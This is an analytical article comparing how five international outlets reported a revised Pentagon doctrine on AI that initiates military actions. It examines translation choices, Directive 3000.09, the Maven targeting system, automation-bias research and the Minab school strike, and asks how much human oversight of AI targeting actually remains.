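| Outlet or reporter | Headline's verb and tense | AI starts actions | Human monitoring | "Fully autonomous" systems | "May" or "might" | Document's warnings | Official assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life.ru | "will entrust", future | yes | yes, as observation | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Punto Informatico | "entrusts", present | yes | yes, as "mere supervision" | no | no | yes, on blind trust | yes, with doubts |
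| Sputnik | "allows", no tense in Chinese | yes | yes, as control | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Amoussou | "revises" and "strengthens", present | yes, "certain steps" | yes, as supervision | no | yes | no | yes |
| RedUSERS | "is", present | no | no | yes | yes | yes, several | yes, as a rule of doctrine |

The Pentagon's official assurance is the only item that all five reports contain, so none of these outlets hid the denial. They differ in where they put it and how far they trust it. Amoussou builds the article around human control, Life.ru and Sputnik place the denial near the end without comment, and Punto Informatico introduces it as the official line and then questions it.

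The five outlets covered the doctrine's warnings least. Three of the reports omit them, so their readers could not know that the drafters themselves had written about moral and legal dilemmas. For Life.ru and Sputnik, lack of space is a more likely reason than hostility, because a hostile account could have made good use of a passage in which the Pentagon admits to moral problems.

The "may" survives in four of the five articles and in none of the headlines.

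### "Monitoring" in four languages

Four of the reports include the passage about machines that start actions, each with a different term for what the person does meanwhile. If Wondrasek's English is right, the term in the original is "human monitoring".

Life.ru used the phrase "под наблюдением человека" ("under human observation"). The Russian word for "observation" can mean watching the stars, a suspect or a hospital patient. It refers only to the watching, though a doctor who keeps a patient under observation will usually step in if something goes wrong. It is roughly the closest Russian equivalent of "monitoring".

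In French, Amoussou wrote "sous la supervision d'un responsable humain". A supervisor normally has authority over the work, and a *responsable* is a person in charge, so the phrase makes the monitor sound something like a superior officer.

Punto Informatico writes that the machine acts "sotto la semplice supervisione di un operatore umano" ("under the mere supervision of a human operator"). Placed before the noun, *semplice* means "mere" and conveys that the supervision is not enough. The phrase may be no further from the English than the French one, since *supervisione* is stronger than "monitoring" and *semplice* weakens it again. But Punto Informatico adds disapproval, and it changes the person from someone in charge to someone at a console.

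Sputnik's "在人类控制下" ("under human control") is the furthest from the original. Chinese has closer words, such as 监控 for monitoring and 监督 for supervision. The same word for control appears again in the official's assurance that commanders keep control over all decisions. In the Chinese text, people have control today and will still have it under the new systems, and the only change is who acts first.

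RedUSERS has no such passage, but it uses the word *supervisión* both for the human role that the Pentagon promises to keep and in the warning about unchecked AI output, where Wondrasek's English has "oversight". The French and Italian writers used their forms of the same word for "monitoring". In English, oversight normally includes the power to correct, but monitoring may not. Readers of the three Romance-language reports cannot see that difference.

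The word "actions" caused similar trouble, because in both Russian and Chinese a machine that "starts actions" can easily sound like one that starts a battle. The Russian word, *действия*, is also part of the ordinary expression for combat, which Life.ru uses two sentences later when describing the speed of fighting. Sputnik uses the Chinese word, 行动, again in its last sentence for the military operations against Iran.

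The official's denial lost its link to the doctrine in the same way. Amoussou wrote that today's tools do not select or strike targets "de manière autonome", which suggests that the official said "autonomously" in English. Life.ru used an adverb meaning "independently", and Sputnik used "自动" ("automatically"), although both used their language's standard word for "autonomous" in the sentence about what future wars may require. Amoussou left that sentence out. As a result, none of the five reports shows that the official was denying, for the present, much the same thing that the doctrine says might become necessary.

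## Choosing a target, starting an action and firing a weapon

The English phrase, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", was already vague, and translation made the word "actions" even less clear. Wondrasek assumes the phrase is about firing, and writes that it ends the assumption "that a human always pulls the trigger". It can be read that way, but "actions" doesn't necessarily include firing.

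### Proposing, choosing, starting, firing

Proposing a target means submitting it to someone who can reject it. Choosing a target means deciding to attack it, and using force means releasing the weapon. Starting an action means making the first move without waiting for a person to ask. It isn't a separate stage in the process, because a machine could do it at any stage, from the first movement of a camera to the launch.

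*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines "target selection" as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets "for engagement". A program that labels a truck as a probable missile launcher has identified the truck but not selected it, because nobody has yet decided to attack it. The definition applies only within the directive, so "select" could have a looser meaning in the targeting doctrine.

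A person and a machine can also divide the work of choosing a target and firing at it. Under the Pentagon's directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected, but its software may track them, rank them and decide when to fire. Conversely, a program could choose the target and a person could fire the weapon. Headlines about choosing targets and headlines about attacks are therefore separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the other.

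### A launcher on a satellite image

Suppose an American satellite photographs a long vehicle parked beside a forest road during a war. It looks like a mobile missile launcher. The Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs' targeting manual, uses mobile ballistic missiles as its example of time-sensitive targets that are "normally known but not located". This means the commander has already decided that such launchers are worth attacking, but the staff don't know where they are.

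They also don't know how long this target will stay. Matthew Fecteau, a US Army lieutenant colonel who works with AI, writes in *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026) that Iraqi crews in the 1991 Gulf War fired their Scud missiles and drove off before American forces could hit them. Any case for letting a machine start an action is strongest with a target like this.

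Image-recognition software labels the vehicle and, without human approval, sends a nearby surveillance drone for a closer view. An operator watches and can send the drone back. This fits the reported phrase. People still decide whether the vehicle is a launcher, whether they may lawfully attack it and whether they should. Redirecting the drone can still cause harm, for instance if it was watching over a patrol that now has no cover.

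The software opens a target folder for the suspected launcher, adds the coordinates and image, and nominates the vehicle as a possible target. Staff still have to validate the target, estimate the harm to civilians and obtain a decision to engage. If they conclude that the vehicle is a timber truck, they reject the nomination.

To match a weapon to the launcher, the software compares the aircraft and missiles within reach and selects a jet twelve minutes away. If it only recommends the jet, the action it has started is displaying that recommendation on a screen. If it also orders the jet to turn toward the launcher, a crew is on its way before anyone has approved an attack, and refusing the attack means calling the crew back. A commander still decides whether to strike, and might prefer a smaller bomb from a slower aircraft because of a village nearby.

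The software fires the weapon while a person watches. That person can at most stop the attack, if there is time. People's only other contribution came earlier, when they decided which kinds of target to attack, in what area and under what rules. Under the directive, this is an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon system, assuming the operator can intervene. The commander's earlier decision about launchers in general would not change that, because a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, does not count as a target an operator has selected.

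A machine can also start the attack on a target that a person chose. Suppose an officer confirms that the vehicle is a launcher and selects it for attack, but it has moved under a bridge. The officer assigns it to an armed drone, whose software waits for the launcher to come out and then fires. The weapon could still be semi-autonomous under the directive.

A convoy of five launchers would be harder to classify, because an officer could choose the convoy and the drone could then choose which vehicle to hit. The directive lets an operator select a "discrete group" of targets. Tan suggests that in theory a drone's computer vision could then identify the particular formation, but it is unclear how the Pentagon interprets the language.

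| Action that the AI starts | What people still decide | Life.ru: AI chooses targets | Punto Informatico: AI starts attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a drone to look | Whether it is a launcher, and whether to attack | False | False |
| Nominates the launcher | Whether to accept the nomination, and whether to attack | True only if choosing includes proposing | False |
| Matches a weapon to it | Whether to attack, and with what | False | False, unless preparations count as an attack |
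| Fires at a launcher that an officer selected | Whether to stop the attack | False | True |
| Picks out a launcher and fires at it | Whether to stop the attack | True | True |

### What the two headlines would need

Life.ru's headline describes AI as choosing "цели для ударов" (targets for strikes). The words "for strikes" bring the headline close to the directive's definition, in which a target is always selected for engagement. Read strictly, the headline is accurate only if a machine decides which launcher to hit.

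The word "selection" can also be read loosely, as many American officers would read it. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, favors AI in the "target selection process" because software can go through far more data than analysts can, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. That is an argument for letting software find and propose targets. An editor who translated "selection" into Russian as "choice" would have been correct but would have left readers with a stronger claim than the original.

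Punto Informatico's subheading, that AI can start attacks, is true only if the machine fires the weapon. The main headline, that the Pentagon is entrusting attacks to algorithms, is arguably true only if the machine does more than fire. If an officer has chosen the launcher as the target and the drone only waits for it to leave the bridge before firing, "entrusting the attack" overstates the drone's role.

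The aim of shortening the time between spotting a target and firing is the article's best support for the headline, but it fits all the readings. If software sends the drone within seconds, when an operator would have needed ten minutes to notice the image and find a free aircraft, the shot comes about ten minutes sooner even though an officer still orders it.

The doctrine's sentence about fully autonomous systems would give both headlines more support if "systems" means weapons, because it would then describe machines that select and engage targets, as in the last row of the table. Life.ru's headline would be right about what the drafters think future wars may require. Punto Informatico's would still go beyond the evidence because it is in the present tense.

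### What Maven does with a launcher today

Current practice helps narrow down what "actions" might mean. US forces already use AI for much of what the launcher example describes, mainly through the Maven Smart System. The fullest public description of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

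Maven collects data from many sources (179 of them at the Middle East command in 2024) on one map. Computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video for possible targets and label each one with a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a target, and Maven lists nearby aircraft or other weapons with their distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm can rank them. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

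Klare adds that commanders can ask for lists of a given kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can go through the damage reports and automatically produce new target lists within minutes.

AI already proposes targets without anyone asking for each yellow box, or for the new list after a strike. According to Sputnik, the doctrine says that people initiate actions under the present rules. That would be wrong about Maven if "actions" included flagging and listing targets, so the drafters probably meant a later step, at least the movement of a drone or an aircraft. This inference is modest, since they may have been describing formal rules without much thought about the software.

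The best-known figures about Maven concern its speed. According to GZERO Media (2026), which interviewed the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models (the technology behind chatbots). With models such as Anthropic's Claude, it could process 5,000. CSIS cites an unnamed official in Manson's book on the project who also describes a fivefold gain in speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The two accounts agree, but both come from Manson, so they count as one source.

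The figure of 5,000 targets a day measures how many candidate targets the system can process, not how many US forces strike. Neither source specifies how much work processing each one involves. By the White House's count, which Klare cites, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. Even on the first day, when Maven helped them hit more than 1,000, the total was far below 5,000. A reader who saw "5,000 targets a day" next to "AI can start attacks" could easily mistake it for a number of attacks.

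Language models may also rank possible targets. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), a defense official says the military might give a chatbot a list of targets and have it recommend which to strike first, with people vetting the answer. The ranking could determine whether an officer sees the launcher at the top of the screen or on the fourth page.

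### Target options "within seconds"

In 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, announced a newer tool that goes a little further, a set of AI agents for targeting and battle management (*DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*). The agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". Palantir is one of the main contractors.

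In the launcher example, an agent might connect the satellite image with an intercepted radio call, work out that the launcher will probably leave within the hour, and offer an officer three ways to respond. The agent would have started the search, the analysis and the proposal before the officer knew the launcher existed.

The press release says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The defense official's statement to Bloomberg, as Sputnik and Amoussou translate it, is almost the same. The official was probably repeating standard language, which supports the guess that the English original had the word "autonomously". Neither statement rules out anything the agents do in the example.

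Outside experts disagree about how well such agents work. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, Vishal Sikka, a former senior executive at the software company SAP, argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces, so it will make things up when a task needs more. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, has seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, and worries more about confident agents with no person responsible for them. A Pentagon intelligence security official not directly involved with Agent Network told Defense One that governing all the department's agents would be nearly impossible.

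David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI "supporting the kill chain" from AI "controlling" it. The kill chain is military slang for the steps from finding a target to striking it. Deptula told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

Deptula's distinction works well for the extremes of the launcher example. Software that sends a drone to look is supporting, and software that picks a launcher and fires at it is controlling. The distinction is less helpful for the cases in between. A program that diverts a jet controls one step without controlling the decision to strike, and the drone waiting by the bridge controls when to fire but not what to fire at. The doctrine's phrase about initiating actions could refer to exactly these cases,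 where either side could cite Deptula's distinction in its favor.

### Has whoever compiles the list already chosen?

Many critics would call it naive to say, as this section has so far, that a machine has not chosen the targets it proposes if a person can still refuse them. An officer can pick only from what is on the screen. If software determines which vehicles get a yellow box, how they rank and which weapon appears beside each, most of the choice has been made before the officer looks. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes AI as entering the decisions themselves, including "whom to target" and what force to use.

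Manson gives the best example in support of the objection. An Army artillery targeter who was at first skeptical of Maven ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. It is hard to say that the targeter chose these targets, despite formally approving each one.

At 5,000 targets a day, one comes up every 17 seconds. CSIS describes an exercise in which about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people worked around the clock and divided 5,000 targets a day among themselves, each target would get just under six minutes of one person's time. This is a rough illustration, since nobody has published how many people review Maven's output or how they divide it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*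 (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised the same concern about speed at a Washington hearing in September.

More time might not be enough either. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at a research organization, argues in AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* that there is little reason to expect people who double-check AI to catch every mistake. Even Fecteau, whose article argues that people still decide, concedes that they may increasingly "validate model logic" when they should challenge it.

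The strike on the school in Minab shows how a mistaken entry on a target list can survive later checks. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that American maps did not show the building's conversion to civilian use, and that it had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told *The New York Times* that the likely cause was human error, not new technology. Fecteau agrees, and adds that reviewers who could have refused the target validated the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews.

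Still, if the objection rests only on the fact that someone else made the list, it applies equally to lists made by human staff. Commanders have long chosen from such lists, and few people would conclude that the analysts choose what the United States bombs. The older process also involved hidden choices. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes recorded around the clock with no one watching the footage, so a launcher might have escaped attack, or a family near one might have gone unnoticed, because there weren't enough analysts.

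A commander can ask an analyst why a truck is on a target list and judge the answer, but may be unable to question a list made by a machine. Manson's targeter had no such answer to judge and had a great many trucks to consider. Whether a person is choosing the targets therefore depends on whether reviewers can see the evidence behind an entry, have time to examine it, and ever reject one. The share of proposals they reject would be especially informative. Reviewers who reject one in five are probably choosing, while a rate of one in ten thousand would mean that either the software is extraordinarily good or the reviewers have stopped looking. None of the public accounts of Maven includes such a figure.

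The objection partly supports Life.ru's headline, because if officers accept whatever Maven proposes, AI is in practice choosing targets. But this would already have been true in the Iran war, weeks before the Pentagon approved the revised doctrine, and it wouldn't depend on the passage about initiating actions. Life.ru's headline would therefore be wrong to place the change in future wars. The objection supports Punto Informatico much less, because even an officer who clicks "accept" without thinking has to order the strike before anything is fired.

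## Approving an attack, monitoring it and leaving it to the machine

US policy does not require a soldier to start every attack, although Punto Informatico reported that this had been a strict rule until now. The relevant text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite in June 2026. It sorts weapons mainly by whether a person or the weapon selects the target, and it bans none of these types.

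### What Directive 3000.09 requires

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only what an operator has selected. Some homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous, provided crews use them in a way that makes the seeker likely to find only the selected target.

Operator-supervised weapons count as autonomous, because they too can select and engage targets on their own. But their designers must give operators a way to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

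The difference is clearest when the operator does nothing, perhaps because the radio link has failed or something on another screen needs attention.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | If the operator does nothing | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Nobody selects a target, so the weapon should not attack | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | The attack goes ahead | Required, with exceptions mainly for defense against incoming attacks |
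| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | The attack goes ahead | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

One standard covers all three. Designers must build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels". The Department of Defense (2012) used the phrase in the first version of the directive. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes in its annotated copy of the 2023 text that the phrase had been central to the American position in UN talks on autonomous weapons, so changing it would have been significant. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for missing a chance to make the phrase clearer.

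Critics think the standard is easy to meet. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), it may be enough for people to have made broader decisions about where and how to use a weapon. The review procedure supports this reading, since it would be pointless if the directive banned weapons that fire without a person's approval. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a similar group must approve it before units receive it. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive the review.

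The standard requires reviewers to verify that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area commanders intended and that, if it can't, it will stop or ask the operator for input. Operators must also have training, a readable display and a clear way to switch functions off, but no provision requires a person to start each attack.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that federal law doesn't fill the gap, and asks Congress to write human control into the annual defense bill. Trump told *Time* in an April interview that a human would always make lethal decisions, Good Morning America reported, but the directive contains no equivalent statement.

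Punto Informatico was closer to the truth about practice. The doctrine, as reported, describes today's systems as "human in the loop", and the 2018 targeting manual has a person approve each engagement. Rules of engagement can also require a soldier to start every attack in a particular operation. The Italian writer, or an earlier source, seems to have turned a description of what US forces usually do into a prohibition, which made the new doctrine look like a repeal. Even the usual practice has exceptions. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) identifies the closest precedent for AI that makes its own decisions as automated air defense, which can complete an engagement without human intervention inside limits that people set in advance.

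The directive also covers only weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that recommends targets, such as the Maven Smart System. They say the assumption that this software leaves human control intact is flawed. Some members of Congress also want rules for such software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

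### The argument that the headlines are right anyway

Someone defending the Russian and Italian headlines could accept all this and reply that the formal rules matter less than what happens at the screen. The argument would go like this:

1. The machine starts the action.
2. The person monitoring it has only seconds to object.
3. That person can't see why the machine acted.
4. People tend to defer to machines, especially under pressure.
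5. So the decision has in effect passed to the machine.

Witnesses raised a similar concern in Congress on 16 September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, Oliverio reported. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses for the hearing, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and a university ethics center. The Russian news site Lenta.ru relayed Oliverio's article a day later, including the concern that the person deciding may lack the time, information or authority to make a meaningful choice. None of the five witnesses is a serving Pentagon official, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics fear than of how targeting staff work.

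The first premise is true only in a vague form, which the reported wording allows. If the action is sending a drone to look at a truck and the monitor misses it, the result is probably just some wasted fuel. The argument works only if the action is an attack or leads to one almost automatically.

The next three premises, if true, would weaken approval as well as monitoring. Requiring an officer's approval adds little control if the officer has eight seconds to decide and no explanation. But when alerts come too fast, an approver who refuses to guess lets targets escape, while a monitor who can't keep up lets attacks go ahead unchecked.

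### How many seconds?

Claims that people have only seconds to judge an AI's output are common, but most have little evidence behind them. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) describes a workflow in which staff must process thousands of outputs and exercise judgment in seconds, but it presents this as a reason for testing, not as a measurement. A hypothetical scenario in The Cove gives an Australian commander 90 seconds to authorize a strike recommended by a partner's AI, including 30 seconds for the legal officer's advice.

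The best-known figure for approval time comes from Gaza, where Israeli personnel reportedly approved recommendations from a system called Lavender after about 20 seconds. The original reporting relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. The Israeli military said its systems were meant to aid human analysis, and called the figures baseless. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also says the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the outcomes reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept.

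Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a witness at the hearing, described to Lawfare a pace of one target struck every 70 seconds in the Iran war. That is about 1,230 a day, which fits the reports of more than 1,000 targets on the first day. The 70 seconds is the interval between strikes, not the time anyone spent on each target. Forces can work on several targets at once, and planners had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war.

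The share of alerts that staff can check is roughly the reviewing time available each hour (3,600 seconds per person on duty) divided by the time needed to check every alert (the number of alerts per hour times the seconds per check). Suppose a team of 20, the size of the Maven cell in the exercise that CSIS describes, works in three shifts, with seven people on duty at a time. That gives 25,200 seconds of reviewing time per hour. The two daily totals below are the reported figures for Maven before and after the Pentagon added language models, and the checking times are assumptions.

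| Alerts | 10 seconds per check | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 an hour (1,000 a day) | all | all | all | 34% |
| 208 an hour (5,000 a day) | all | all | 40% | 7% |

Seven people can look at everything if each look takes less than about two minutes, but they don't have time to investigate it all. Five minutes might be enough to compare a satellite image with an older one, but probably not to find out who uses the building.

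Staff have much more time for each target if they examine only those that forces are about to strike. At the war's average of about 340 strikes a day, the same seven people would have half an hour for each. On a day with 1,000 strikes, they would have ten minutes. So software that proposes 5,000 targets a day doesn't by itself reduce human review to seconds. That happens if commanders strike more targets without adding reviewers, or if alerts come in bursts and commanders refuse to let any wait.

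Monitoring is different because the weapon's timing determines how long the operator has to step in. If an armed drone picks out a launcher, shows the target on a screen and fires ten seconds later, the operator has those ten seconds to stop the attack, plus the missile's flight time if the missile can still be diverted. An operator watching six such drones may be bored for hours until two of them find targets at once. Extra staff help only if they are already watching when that happens.

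ARI wants the law to require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. It argues that, at AI speeds, an operator could comply with the directive by authorizing a recommendation after a quick scan, or the military could automate the step with no approval at all. The delay would rule out instant firing, but five seconds is very little time to judge anything unfamiliar.

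The second premise is therefore plausible for some monitored weapons and unproven for the approval of targets. The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon also depends on this premise. If operators don't have time to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, the weapon doesn't meet the definition, even if someone is watching it.

### What a monitor can see

On paper, the third premise is false for weapons, because the directive requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand and audit, and clear feedback on what the system is doing. But those requirements don't cover a program that only recommends targets. The Brennan Center adds that the military has trouble inspecting targeting algorithms owned by private companies.

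An explanation may not help much anyway. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. The most effective designs got users to check the output themselves. A reviewer doesn't need to know how software recognized a launcher if a clear photograph shows the launcher. The problem arises when the software's conclusion rests on something a person can't check in the time available, such as a pattern in a thousand phone records.

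The machine can also make mistakes that are hard to spot. The Brennan Center reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. The software has probably improved since then, but people check less carefully when a system is nearly always right.

### Do people defer to machines?

Psychologists call over-reliance on a machine's output *automation bias*. The opposite error, rejecting a machine's good advice, is *algorithm aversion*.

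*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. The participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, Russia and China, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden plane. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

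Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure understates how often they deferred, because they had no reason to change when the advice agreed with them. There were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so it would have disagreed with them in about half the rounds. They may have changed their answer in nearly half of those.

That is weaker support for the fourth premise than it sounds, because these people were close to guessing. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when tossing a coin would get 2.5, and someone who can't tell the planes apart loses little by listening to advice.

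With AI advice, the predicted rate of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those in the middle and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. In the military, that would be a concern mainly with people who have had a short course and a few good experiences with AI.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. During practice, the cadets identified aircraft correctly 77% of the time and the civilians 52%. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%.

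Those percentages understate how often both groups followed wrong advice, because they seem to be shares of all such rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the predicted rates were 8.3% for the cadets, or about one time in twelve, and 18.2% for the other group.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible, but officers will be suitably cautious only if what they hear about a system's reliability is true.

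The study also found that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would count against the claim that people defer to machines. But the figure is hard to trust because it seems to include rounds in which correct advice matched the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to reject. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with advice in total. The 45% figure is based on 516 rounds, nearly the same number.

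Both errors have happened. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected that output and shot the plane down. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine errors, made worse by a habit of relying on the automated settings.

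None of the experiments tested monitoring. Participants always committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a Maven user sees the yellow box first. Every round also asked participants for a decision, while a monitor has to notice, without any prompt, that one action among many is wrong. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses such a mistake. They also cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone monitoring a very accurate weapon may be the most likely to miss an error, because hundreds of correct engagements have given them no reason to expect one.

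So people do defer to the machine, more when they can't do the task themselves and less when they have trained for it. It is a reasonable guess that monitors in combat would also defer, but the cadets had no lives at stake and their reward was a tiny amount of course credit.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Wondrasek gives a figure of 120 children, and Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) gives about the same number. These figures are consistent with the officials' count if the 168 include adults.

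The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. Livingstone cites an analysis of satellite images in which Amnesty International found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. American analysts therefore had about ten years to notice the change.

The cause is less certain. In the early accounts in Klare's article and *The New York Times*, officials blamed old maps, a poorly supervised target list and human error. *Newsweek* cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and adds that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. AI may have put the school on the list, failed to remove it, or had no significant part in the error.

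No public account suggests that a machine started this attack while a person watched. According to Fecteau's commentary in Global Security Review, people approved the target after looking at pictures of it, though this is one officer's account and not an official finding. Punto Informatico's strict rule would not have saved the school, because a soldier starting the attack would have had the same wrong information.

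Speed may have contributed, since this was one of more than 1,000 targets that day. But another hour of review would have helped only if someone had used it to consult a newer source. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the problem comes partly from workflows that depend on incomplete or outdated data, not only from the AI's error rate. A reviewer who checks a target list against the database that produced it will usually find no discrepancy, even if the database is out of date.

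### The military's reply

Publicly, the Pentagon has mostly defended the results. Stanley (2026), the department's AI chief, told a House committee in May that the Iran campaign was proving the power of AI-enabled warfare. In Stanley's view, the technology worked and the question now was how to extend it to more than three million users. This does little to answer critics who worry about how well people check targets.

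Officers and analysts have better replies. One is that delay also leads to deaths, because a launcher that escapes can fire again. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for policy action on autonomous weapons but accepts that there is a serious case for them, since AI handles information at a speed and scale no human team can match. Another reply is that automation in targeting is not new, as Deptula, the retired general, told Task & Purpose. He also insisted that supporting the kill chain is different from controlling it.

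The most direct reply to the argument's conclusion is that people exercise judgment before the attack as well as during it. They choose the area, the kinds of target, the hours of operation and the acceptable risk to civilians, and they test the weapon. If it then fires at a launcher inside those limits, a commander has made most of the decision. Kahn and colleagues argue similarly that if standing orders tell staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the senior officers who wrote the orders are at fault for the bad outcomes. On this view, the decision has passed to higher-ranking people at an earlier stage, rather than to the machine.

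This is right about responsibility, but it doesn't fully address the worry about control. Summers, writing mainly about software that recommends targets, explains that under British targeting doctrine the legal adviser considers whether forces *could* lawfully strike and the policy adviser considers whether they *should*. A lawful strike might still anger a country whose help is essential to a peace settlement, or make local people stop providing intelligence. No one can decide a week in advance whether forces should strike each truck that might appear on a forest road, and no one will decide it on the day if the monitor has only ten seconds.

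Summers proposes redesigning oversight rather than giving up speed, with allied governments agreeing now on which judgments must stay human. The Cove suggests practical steps, including a second authority for high-risk strikes and a legal officer who checks whether the target is lawful using evidence independent of the AI. That legal check might have caught the error in Minab, though it would take longer than ten seconds.

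The fifth premise therefore doesn't hold in every case. A person still makes the decision if they start or approve the attack, have their own evidence and have time to use it. The decision about a particular target passes to the machine when the weapon selects that target itself and the monitor can't realistically intervene, although people remain responsible for having sent the weapon. The published wording doesn't show which of these cases the doctrine's drafters meant.

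### When approval is too slow

Missile defense is the hardest case for requiring a person to approve every shot. Suppose 20 missiles appear 25 kilometers from a warship, each flying at 300 meters per second. The first will hit in about 83 seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to examine and approve each interception, the ship can stop only eight before the rest arrive, even if every interceptor works and takes no time to fly. A supervised system can engage all 20 while the officer watches for a reason to stop it, such as an airliner in the line of fire.

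Monitoring is also easier to justify here because the targets are missiles with nobody aboard, and the sky around a warship usually contains fewer civilians than a town does. The crew can decide before the attack when to switch the system on. Holding fire is also risky, since a missile may sink the ship.

The Pentagon's policy exempts operator-supervised weapons from the senior review if their purpose is to defend bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and if they select only equipment as targets. A similar exemption covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles. If the doctrine's passage on AI that initiates actions refers to such defenses, it describes something the Pentagon already allowed, and the change would be small.

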